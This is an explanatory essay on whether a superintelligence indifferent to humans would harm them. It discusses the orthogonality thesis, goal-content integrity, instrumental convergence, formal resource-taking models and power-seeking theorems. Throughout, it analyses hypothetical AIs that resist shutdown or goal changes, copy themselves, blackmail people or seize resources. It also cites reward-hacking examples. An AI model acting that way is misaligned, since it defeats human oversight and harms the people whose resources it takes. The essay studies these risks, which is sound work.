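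Atkins values the idea of an uninterested AI because it deflates human self-importance. He thinks it is conceited to imagine an AI either saving or exterminating humanity, since both stories put humans at the center of its concerns. He asks when his readers last tried to talk to an anthill, helped the ants improve it or fought a gun battle with them. He suggests that an AI's interest in people might likewise shrink as the gap in intelligence grows.

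The comparison is a good remedy for vanity but less convincing as reassurance, because Hawking's engineer has nothing against ants either and still floods their anthill. Atkins also supposes that someone who woke up beside an anthill would quickly move somewhere else. That is true of a person who was only sleeping there, but an owner who wanted to build on the land would stay.

Grba complains that AI in fiction often becomes a cliché with "heavy anthropocentric baggage", which exposes the human belief that we are exceptional. Plots about machines that lose interest in people keep much of that baggage, even though they seem to leave it behind. The merged mind tells Case what it has become, Samantha says goodbye tenderly, Manhattan discusses his plans with Veidt before he goes, and Golem gives a farewell lecture, parts of which Popp believes were meant for Creve alone. Only Annie leaves without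 a word to anybody. The other stories let their human characters feel that they mattered enough to deserve an explanation, which an indifferent mind would have no reason to give unless it wanted something in return.

Lem seems to have understood how much people would want that explanation. After Golem falls silent, most of the public is relieved, buys books about its supposed madness, and soon forgets it. A handful take its silence as a personal rejection, and Popp calls them intellectual orphans. He and Creve had arranged Golem's guest lists and talked with it at night, and they privately believed that it had chosen them. Looking back, Popp thinks Golem knew about this illusion and was indifferent to it.

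## Does greater intelligence change what a mind cares about?

Bender stops caring about Fry as he becomes more intelligent, and one of Lem's professors expects any sufficiently advanced computer to question the values its makers gave it. Other people hope that a mind far wiser than ours would also be kinder. Both views depend on the assumption that greater intelligence changes a mind's final goals in a particular direction.

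The standard argument against that assumption is the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated it as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from treating intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles (orthogonal) to each other. If the thesis is true, almost every point on the graph represents a possible mind. One of those minds is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Its intelligence would make it very good at counting sand but would not lead it to find the work pointless.

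Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He qualifies his claim with "more or less" because it has a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence that is indifferent to humans, because a goal that leaves out human welfare can be very simple and doesn't have to involve wanting to be stupid.

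### Hume on reason and desire

The idea goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who learns that the building is on fire will run for the exit only if she also wants to escape. Reasoning can help her find the exit, but it doesn't give her the wish to live. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

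If Hume was right, no discovery could by itself give a superintelligence a new final goal. Many philosophers think he was wrong, but Bostrom gives three reasons why the orthogonality thesis might be true even if he was. Some beliefs might motivate on their own, but a strong enough existing desire could outweigh them. A mind might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Engineers might even build a system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires but still steers the world towards a goal.

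Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent than skill at getting what it wants. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at acting on it, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. An AI might likewise have goals that some philosophers would call irrational and still be very good at achieving them.

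### Possible, likely and lasting

People use the orthogonality thesis to support three different claims:

- Possibility: a superintelligence could have almost any final goal.
- Likelihood: the superintelligences that people actually build may well have goals that leave humans out.
- Stability: a mind's final goals stay fixed as its intelligence grows.

Bostrom's claim is only about possibility, and he warns in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might not be easy in practice. Possible outcomes can differ greatly in likelihood, just as a loaded die can land on any face but lands on some far more often than others.

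Bostrom offered a reason to think indifference likely. He expected an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi to be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal themselves, but less obviously true if developers start by training a system on a huge collection of human writing, which is full of human concerns. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) asked how intelligence might lead to moral behaviour. A clever AI might find good conduct useful, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that these routes were either insufficient or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately prepared for them.

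The claim that a superintelligence *could* be indifferent to humanity is true if just one such mind is possible, even if many other combinations of goals and intelligence are impossible. Someone who warns that people will probably build one must also show that this is likely.

Neither argument requires an AI's goals to stay the same. An AI might care about people at first and later stop, or it might switch from counting sand to calculating pi and be indifferent to people throughout. Stability matters more to designers who want to know whether an AI that cares about people will continue to do so. The case for an indifferent superintelligence would fail if minds reliably came to care about humans as they grew more intelligent, whatever they first wanted.

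### What the thesis implies for Bender

The thesis allows for a brilliant Bender who sits in his cave and wants nothing for Fry, and for an equally brilliant Bender who devotes the processing power of the universe to Fry's happiness. If intelligence is skill at getting what one wants, a robot who wants his friend to be happy should become a better friend as he gets smarter. He would foresee the trip over the falls in a barrel and prevent it. Becoming more intelligent gives Bender no reason to stop caring about Fry, so something else must have changed his goals.

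Cubert might have carelessly deleted Bender's affection for Fry while clearing the old catchphrases out of Bender's memory. Bostrom has a similar worry about an AI made by copying a human brain. The copy might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them through later enhancement, but the copying or the enhancement could also corrupt them. If Bender lost his affection this way, he would have been damaged, though he might well describe the change as enlightenment.

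Greater intelligence often changes a mind's instrumental goals, and an observer can mistake that for a change in what it ultimately wants. A commuter who discovers a faster road stops using the old one, but she still wants to get to work.

### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows he would kill people if he took it. He judges the pill by the goals he has now, so the satisfaction his later self would get from killing does not count in its favour. Yudkowsky made the same point about himself in the draft of his chapter on AI risk, where he says he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder.

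Bostrom calls the resulting instrumental goal *goal-content integrity*. Let U be the agent's present score for outcomes, and V the score it would use after a change of goals. If the agent keeps U, it will later choose option a, which has the highest U of all the options open to it. If it switches to V, it will choose some option b, which has the highest V. Because a has the highest U,

U(a) ≥ U(b)

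The agent makes the decision while it still has U, so it never gains by switching and usually loses.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies this to a *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If it asked whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would have to judge by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has. In most situations, keeping its current goal would lead to more paperclips than switching would, so it would keep it.

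The inequality assumes that the agent has the same options whichever goal it adopts, but other agents may react to the goal itself. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that can read the paperclip maximizer's code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

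Bostrom lists less dramatic exceptions. An agent whose partners can inspect its goals might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, because they would not otherwise trust it to honor a deal. It might also delete part of its goals if that part was unlikely to matter enough to justify the memory it used. A very slight concern for human welfare would be an obvious candidate because it would almost never affect a choice, though a mind with plenty of memory would save little by removing it.

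An AI has a reason to protect the goals it already has, so an indifferent AI may resist anyone who tries to make it kind. For the same reason, an AI that cares about people would want to avoid becoming indifferent. Bender can already predict events when he takes the flying robots' processors. If he still cared about Fry then, he should have foreseen the effect on their friendship and left the processors alone.

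Perhaps Bender wanted loftier thoughts more than he wanted his friend, or perhaps he lost his concern for Fry too gradually to notice. If each of the eleven processors he adds in the episode took away a tenth of his remaining concern, he would end up with about 31% of the original amount (0.9¹¹). An agent that considered only one processor at a time might accept every one without considering the total loss.

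### How goals might change all the same

The Gandhi argument describes what an agent has reason to do if it knows what it wants, foresees what a change would do to it, and can prevent that change. Real systems may not meet these conditions.

A mind may discover that its goal refers to something that does not exist. Around 1800, many chemists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose engineers who believed this had built an AI to keep as much caloric as possible in a house. When the AI learned that caloric does not exist, it might decide to maximise the temperature of the house instead, or its total heat energy. These are different goals, since a cold swimming pool holds far more heat energy than a hot cup of tea. Bostrom mentions that an agent may need to translate its goals when its basic picture of the world changes. The AI cannot simply protect its old goal, because it first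 has to decide what that goal means without caloric.

An AI that wants humans to flourish could face the same problem if engineers learned to run copies of human brains on computers. If it counted the copies as human, it might value a trillion contented copies more than everyone now alive. If it decided that "human" had never been a useful category, its concern might spread to all animals or disappear.

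Conflicting motives can also change what a mind cares about. People often have final goals that conflict, and Bostrom notes that some might want to revise them to reduce the conflict. Suppose developers train an AI both to please customers and to close their cases quickly. These motives conflict when a distressed customer wants to talk for an hour. On reflection, the AI might conclude that closing cases matters only because it pleases people, or that pleasing people matters only because it helps to close cases. The second conclusion would make it indifferent to its customers, and intelligence itself does not favour the first.

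Loosemore is more hopeful in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He argues that an AI would be logically incoherent if its makers programmed it to be friendly but it did terrible things to people. He thinks it would probably detect this flaw in its design and modify itself to become more stable and safer. But the AI could also resolve the contradiction by giving up its friendliness.

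Some researchers doubt that an advanced AI would have a single settled goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider an AI guided by many learned rules of thumb that compete with one another and respond to different situations. They reply that such an AI could probably still plan, and would therefore see that gaining power is useful. This is a good argument about how the AI would behave, but it doesn't settle what the AI would care about after thinking through its motives.

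Developers can also change an AI's goals by training it further, without its agreement. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, a formula gives it a numerical reward, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to high rewards. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward, however silly. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to move in circles endlessly because a loophole in the rules let them collect points that way.

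Dung takes this as evidence that skill and goals vary independently in present AI, because he thinks the reward largely determines what the system pursues. On another view, which he and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, the reward only shapes the system's habits and never becomes something it wants. Either way, more training could add concern for people or remove it. Dung leaves open whether training on any reward at all could produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could, a system with those abilities would have some limit on its goals.

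Häggström, crediting Stuart Armstrong, pictures all these changes as a path that an AI's final goal traces through the space of possible goals as the AI develops. The path may settle somewhere. If the orthogonality thesis holds in a strong form, the path could settle almost anywhere. At the other extreme, all paths might lead to the same place. There might also be a limited number of places where paths settle, in which case designers would need to start the AI near a good one. Most objections to the thesis are attempts to show that intelligence makes goals that include human welfare more likely.

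### Would a superintelligence discover that it ought to care?

The oldest hope is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and do it. The simplest version starts from the premise that people who reason well in general also tend to reason well about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great 20th-century scientists supported the Nazis. The philosopher Peter Railton adds that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, and argues that learning facts and learning values may depend on each other. If so, engineers might struggle to build a highly intelligent mind without moral sensitivity.

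Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis concerns goals, not the ability to reason about morality. A superintelligence might write the world's best papers on ethics without caring about anything in them. The evidence from scientists also comes from a very narrow range of minds. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with all the minds that could exist. Nearly all the scientists in Aaronson's example presumably already had ordinary human sympathies, and intelligence may have helped them act on those sympathies, which a sand-counter would lack.

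A more ambitious version relies on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (*moral realism*), that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (*moral internalism*). Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

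Both views have support among specialists in metaethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% did so for internalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27% would accept or lean towards both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung accepts all three premises for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusion. He considers an amoralist, a person who understands moral theory but feels no pull to act on it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that when an amoralist calls killing wrong, he isn't making a genuine moral judgement, because he lacks the motivation that such a judgement requires. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips,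 but the truth of internalism wouldn't prevent the killing.

The objection works only if any sufficiently intelligent mind that grasps a moral truth will act on it, however engineers built that mind. Häggström calls the combination of views that would guarantee this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but does not claim to have refuted it. He admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his case, and that he partly assumes it is false when he says a paperclip maximizer can have a stable goal. Nobody seems to have shown how a machine would be guaranteed to act on moral truths if its makers gave it no motive to do so.

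Moral truth might also be worse for humans than the objection assumes. Häggström discusses a passage in Bostrom's book about what would follow if maximising pleasure were the right thing to do. A superintelligence that acted on this would rearrange matter, including us, into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would count as caring under the definition given earlier, because human pleasure would raise its score, but it would kill everyone to make room for more efficient sources of pleasure.

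### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different fault. In their reconstruction, the usual argument for AI risk has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid. An AI would need *general intelligence*, the broad human kind, to escape control, but only *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to serve a goal that someone else has set, can go with any goal.

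Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. They argue that an AI that could take over the world would have to think like the general. They then imagine a superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who warn about AI suppose that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go, since the line between the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary.

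Häggström replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, but would not have to accept it. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. One statement that Müller and Cannon think the Go player should be able to reach is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For this player, utility means games won. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone does not change its utility, so the statement is false as the player understands it. The player could still correctly conclude that killing everyone would be terrible for humans, without caring about that.

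The example of the general seems to support Häggström's view. The general may give up a battle to win the war, but she changes an instrumental goal and keeps the final one. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a young child win at chess, and the same reply applies. He can look beyond the game and see that the child's enjoyment matters more because he already cares about the child.

However, people do sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, and defenders of orthogonality find this harder to explain. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, but this leaves out most of what people live for. Häggström thinks that humans change direction because they don't clearly know what they want, whereas a superintelligence would. That is true of a paperclip maximizer by definition, but an AI whose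 training gave it competing motives might be as confused as we are. Müller and Cannon are right that such an AI could rethink its goals, but it would have to judge them by motives it already had, so the result would depend on its training.

### Values that develop with intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that values and intelligence are separate in any real mind. He argues that the two evolved together in animals, because perception and learning exist to pick out what matters for survival. When a berry tastes bitter, for example, the taste is both a prediction that the berry may be poisonous and a reason to spit it out.

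He adds that any intelligent system needs values to decide what deserves attention. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all, so a system has to ignore nearly everything from the start. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learned to do this from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorbed human values in the process. He puts the probability at zero that such a model, asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, would suggest using human flesh.

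Heylighen's account of evolution is plausible, but it doesn't lead to concern for humans. He himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness. A shark's perception is full of values, as he uses the term, but none of them concerns a swimmer's welfare.

The need to ignore most possibilities doesn't change what a mind cares about either. Chess programs beat every human without examining 10⁸⁸ games, and they choose which moves to examine only by what helps them win. A mind devoted to paperclips could likewise pay attention to steel and wire and ignore most facts about people. Heylighen answers that an obsession with a single goal would make an AI too rigid for the real world, where it could never list every obstacle, from termites to sunspots. But a manager can run a factory without a complete list of obstacles. Rigidity may well be a weakness of the single-minded systems engineers can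 build today, but that doesn't rule out a more flexible one.

Heylighen's argument about human writing is the strongest of the three. A superintelligence built from a language model would start out with a detailed grasp of human concerns and with habits of speech and action that reflect them. This makes a sand-counter less likely than one would expect from Bostrom's remark about simple goals. But a model that predicts text has to learn how murderers talk as well as how doctors do, and developers then change its behaviour with reinforcement learning.

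Heylighen also gives an example that is hard to reconcile with his probability of zero. He says an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and he wants developers to train models to refuse such steps. That training would be unnecessary if human writing reliably kept a model from coming up with harmful methods. He also holds that language models have only "acquired preferences" and no goals of their own. A system with no final goals would be indifferent in the same way a chess program is, even if it had learned to write kindly.

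## Why an indifferent AI can still do great harm

An ordinary chess program is harmless because it can only choose moves. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, opened his paper "The Basic AI Drives" with a robot that can also act in the world, but whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

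Nobody has to program these aims into the robot. It can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on. In a later note, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to friends. More computing power would help the robot choose better moves. It could also use extra money to buy chess books and hire tutors, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013).

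Bostrom generalised the idea in the same 2012 paper that contains the orthogonality thesis. In what he called *instrumental convergence*, he claimed that certain intermediate goals would help agents across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

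All five are useful to the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom introduced in 2003. If someone destroys it, it makes no more paperclips, and if someone gives it another goal, it will probably make fewer. Greater intelligence helps it find quicker ways to bend wire, better technology gives it access to more metal, and more metal lets it make more paperclips. It is indifferent to people, but their cities, farms and bodies contain matter it could use, and its goal never gives it a reason to stop collecting matter. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly suggested that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers.

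Some philosophers dispute parts of the list. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which contradicts the argument about Gandhi and the pill. But the case for harm doesn't depend on goal preservation. An AI that wants more resources may take them from people even if it doesn't care whether its goals are later changed.

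### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument about resources into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They wanted to test the common reassurance that an AI with no interest in the part of the world where humans live would ignore it and act elsewhere.

Their model world consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. The agent has a pool of resources, meaning anything that makes actions possible, including energy, machines and technical knowledge. At every time step:

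1. The agent divides its resources among the regions and may hold some back.
2. In each region, it picks one of the actions that those resources allow. It can always do nothing, which needs no resources.
3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and the action there. The action may use up resources or produce new ones, and whatever is left returns to the pool.

When the agent stops, it scores the final state of the world by adding up a score for each region:

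U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent chooses a plan with the highest U among those it could carry out. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. Suppose people live in a region h to which the agent is indifferent.

Suppose a plan leaves region h alone, and we add a side project there that gives back whatever it uses and also produces something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a project a *cheap lunch* and give the example of making solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Their formal definition is stricter and requires the project to give back everything at every step. If the project uses only resources that the plan would have left idle, it cannot lower the agent's score, because the other regions end up exactly as before and nothing that happens in region h counts. So if the original plan was one of the best,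 the plan with the side project is too. So far, the agent has no reason to prefer either staying out of region h or going in.

An indifferent agent gains a reason to enter region h when the extra resources it would get there are useful elsewhere. Let u be the highest score the agent can reach in the other regions without taking anything from region h, and let v be the score it can reach in those regions with the extra resources. If v is greater than u, all of the agent's best plans take something from region h.

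Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend this to an agent with slight concern. Let Δ be the biggest difference that events in region h can make to the agent's score. Every best plan still takes something from the region if

v − u > Δ

For example, suppose the best state of region h is worth 3 points more to the agent than the worst, and the region's resources would add 5 points if used elsewhere. Even if taking them turns the best state into the worst, the agent gains 2 points overall.

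These theorems show that the agent takes something, but not how much. An AI that removed one fallen branch from region h would satisfy them. To show how much an agent can take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world in which each region is a string of bits (0s and 1s). The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it forever and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but bits in region h don't count.

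Suppose region h has four bits, and the only other region contains 0000. If the agent stays out of region h, it has to burn two of the zeros to turn the other two into ones, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in region h, it can turn all four zeros into ones, and it scores 4. With longer strings and more regions, the agent still burns every bit in region h, or all but one, as long as the other regions contain enough zeros to use the energy on.

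Suppose instead that the agent values 1s in region h, and that the people there need the pattern 0110 to live. If the agent has the energy, it turns the pattern into 1111. Otherwise, it burns the zeros it can't convert until at most one zero is left, so the people lose their pattern either way.

### What the region model assumes

The agent in the model always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model doesn't show when a more limited AI would start to behave like this. They expect that a powerful system which roughly maximises a score would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they haven't proved this.

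In the model, actions in one region affect the others only through the shared pool of resources, whereas real pollution and armies cross borders. The agent is also outside the world, so nothing that happens in region h can damage it. If the inhabitants resist, the agent counts this only as a lower return on the side project.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to test the reassurance that an indifferent AI would leave humanity alone. Within these limits, their model shows that such an AI leaves a region alone only if taking its resources would use more than it yields. Richer regions elsewhere don't protect region h, because the agent can take from both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that taking the Earth's resources would very likely yield more than it uses, because the planet is so rich in energy, but this is a claim about physics that the theorems do not settle.

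### When a goal leaves something out

The agent in the region model takes things from people it has no connection with. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI that works for people but whose goal omits something they value. This case is likely more common, because designers can rarely list everything that matters to them.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people value several features of the world, and the AI's goal mentions only some of them. All the features draw on limited resources, so beyond a certain point, increasing one means reducing another. The two researchers prove that if the AI's work settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly to get a little more of something in its goal, so the state would not be final.

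Suppose a valley has ten units of land to divide between factories, f, and habitat, h, so that f + h = 10. People value both with diminishing returns, for a total value of √f + √h, but the AI's objective includes only f.

| Factories f | Habitat h | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An even split is best for people. If the AI starts with one factory, each new one makes people better off, up to the fifth. An engineer who stopped testing there would think the AI was working well. Each factory after that makes people worse off, and the last one does more damage than the previous four together (0.84 against 0.47).

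Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls. This happens whichever two of the four features the designers choose.

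The size of the loss depends on what people value. If they valued simply f + h, they would get 10 from any division of the land and lose nothing from the omission. The square roots probably understate the danger, because they let factories make up for a missing habitat, which assumes that people could survive without one. If people instead valued ln f + ln h, an even split would give 3.22, and the value would fall without limit as h approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

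### When would an indifferent AI stop?

Diminishing returns in the AI's own goal do not protect the habitat. An AI that maximises √f gains less from the tenth factory than from the first, but it still gains something, so it builds all ten because it gives no weight to h. The result about omitted features holds for any goal that always rises with the features it includes, however slowly.

Diminishing returns begin to matter when taking has a cost. Suppose each unit of land costs the AI c points to convert, so that it maximises √f − c × f. The best amount to take is then

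f = 1 / (4c²)

or all ten units if this comes to more than ten. With c = 0.25, the AI takes four units and leaves six. An AI that maximised f itself would take all ten at the same cost, because each unit is worth a full point and costs a quarter of one. So people do better if the AI's returns diminish and its costs are high, but they need both, and the costs may not stay high. If better machines reduce c from 0.25 to 0.1, the formula gives 25 units, and the AI takes the whole valley.

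An AI can keep finding uses for resources even when its goal seems limited. Suppose it wants at least 1,000 paperclips and gives no extra credit for more. If it maximises the *probability* that it has 1,000, there is always something left to do after it has made them, because it may have miscounted or someone may steal a box. If more guards and sensors raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%, its expected score goes up, and nothing in its goal counts against taking people's land for them. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* lists a similar example, a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. It could use far more resources to guard the button than it needs to press it.

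The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent might *satisfice* rather than maximise, accepting any plan whose expected result passes some threshold. A satisficer that needs a 99% chance of 1,000 paperclips can buy a few boxes and stop. This is a substantial improvement, because the AI no longer has a reason to keep taking more. But turning a town into paperclips also passes the threshold, and an indifferent satisficer has no reason to prefer the boxes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that it could also pass the threshold by building a powerful AI that maximises. Whether a satisficer is dangerous therefore depends on which plans it thinks of first. If it starts with simple, ordinary ones, it may well be safe for most tasks.

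Training could also produce an AI that wants resources for their own sake, even if its designers meant it to stop gathering them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple model of this mistake. An agent can reach a final goal worth a large reward M, but must then wait a long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. It can also stay at an instrumental goal, which is only a means to the final one and should earn nothing. If the designers mistakenly give it even a small reward, such as M/20, for each step it spends there, it may never leave. For example, if each visit to the final goal takes 100 steps, including the wait, the agent earns an average of M/100 per step, a fifth of what it gets by staying at the instrumental goal.

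### Do most goals call for power?

The paperclip maximizer seeks resources because of its particular goal. Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals, and some philosophers have asked how much we can infer about an agent if we know nothing about its goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He grants only that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He denies that it would be biased towards survival. Clark (2026) quotes him in *The Veto Variable* as saying that we should not give better than even odds that such an agent will choose what promotes its own survival. Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it could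 leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome. He then considers an agent with random goals choosing between two positions. If one position offers every lottery the other does and more, the agent is more likely to choose that position than the other. If that position widens the agent's choices in every direction, as money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

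Tarsney thinks this supports the claim that survival is a convergent goal, because a dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living one could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. The argument seems right for an agent that cares only about paperclips, but it fails for one that cares whether it exists. For that agent, doing nothing is not the same as being dead, and if its desires are random, it is as likely to want to be dead as alive. This may explain part of Tarsney's disagreement with Gallow.

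However, Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can both cover every case and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers A, where it is certain to be satisfied, to B, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3, so neither position is more powerful for agents in general.

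Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power is partly true, but may be of little use for predicting what an AI will do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have many rivals and seeking power is risky. It is much more useful for predicting what an AI with a good chance of nearly absolute power will do, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever one wants. Tarsney leaves open whether real AIs will have anything like random goals, and whether an agent that gains power must take it from others. A group of friends can all have complete power over a pizza order, for example, if each would accept any topping another suggested.

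Gallow and Tarsney weaken the claim that *most* possible minds would seek power over humans, but they do much less to weaken the argument about an indifferent AI whose goal is known. The theorems about regions don't involve counting goals or drawing them at random. An agent that is indifferent to region h and can use what is there will take some of it, even if most other agents would not.

### The argument that power is not worth any price

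Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad denies that the leading arguments establish it, but he does not claim to have shown that it is false.

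He grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that a country may similarly want power without wanting to destroy every competitor, since it may care at least modestly about the people in those countries.

Both examples depend on concern for others. A strictly indifferent bank robber has none of Thorstad's reasons to hold back, except perhaps a rule against robbery that he follows for its own sake. So the examples support the view that AIs may not turn out indifferent, but they don't show that an indifferent AI would be harmless. Thorstad seems to recognise this, because he asks why anyone should expect developers to deploy an AI that puts far too little weight on human disempowerment. An AI that slightly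 overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, but not in a way that threatened anyone.

He accepts that training can give systems goals that nobody intended. For example, one simulated agent that learned to open chests with keys later collected keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He also asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since an AI that can give the right answer may still act on a different goal.

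Thorstad's other target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and imagined shuffling the rewards among the states. For most shuffles, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. A machine that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so for most rewards the best policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

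Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, and that there is little argument for the step from one to the other. He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If defenders of the theorem answer that a sensible agent would see through the trick, they can no longer argue from the number of options alone.

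I think his last objection is the most important. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we also list blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but this gives us no reason to expect him to become one. Engineers don't shuffle an AI's values at random either. Its values depend on how they train it, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

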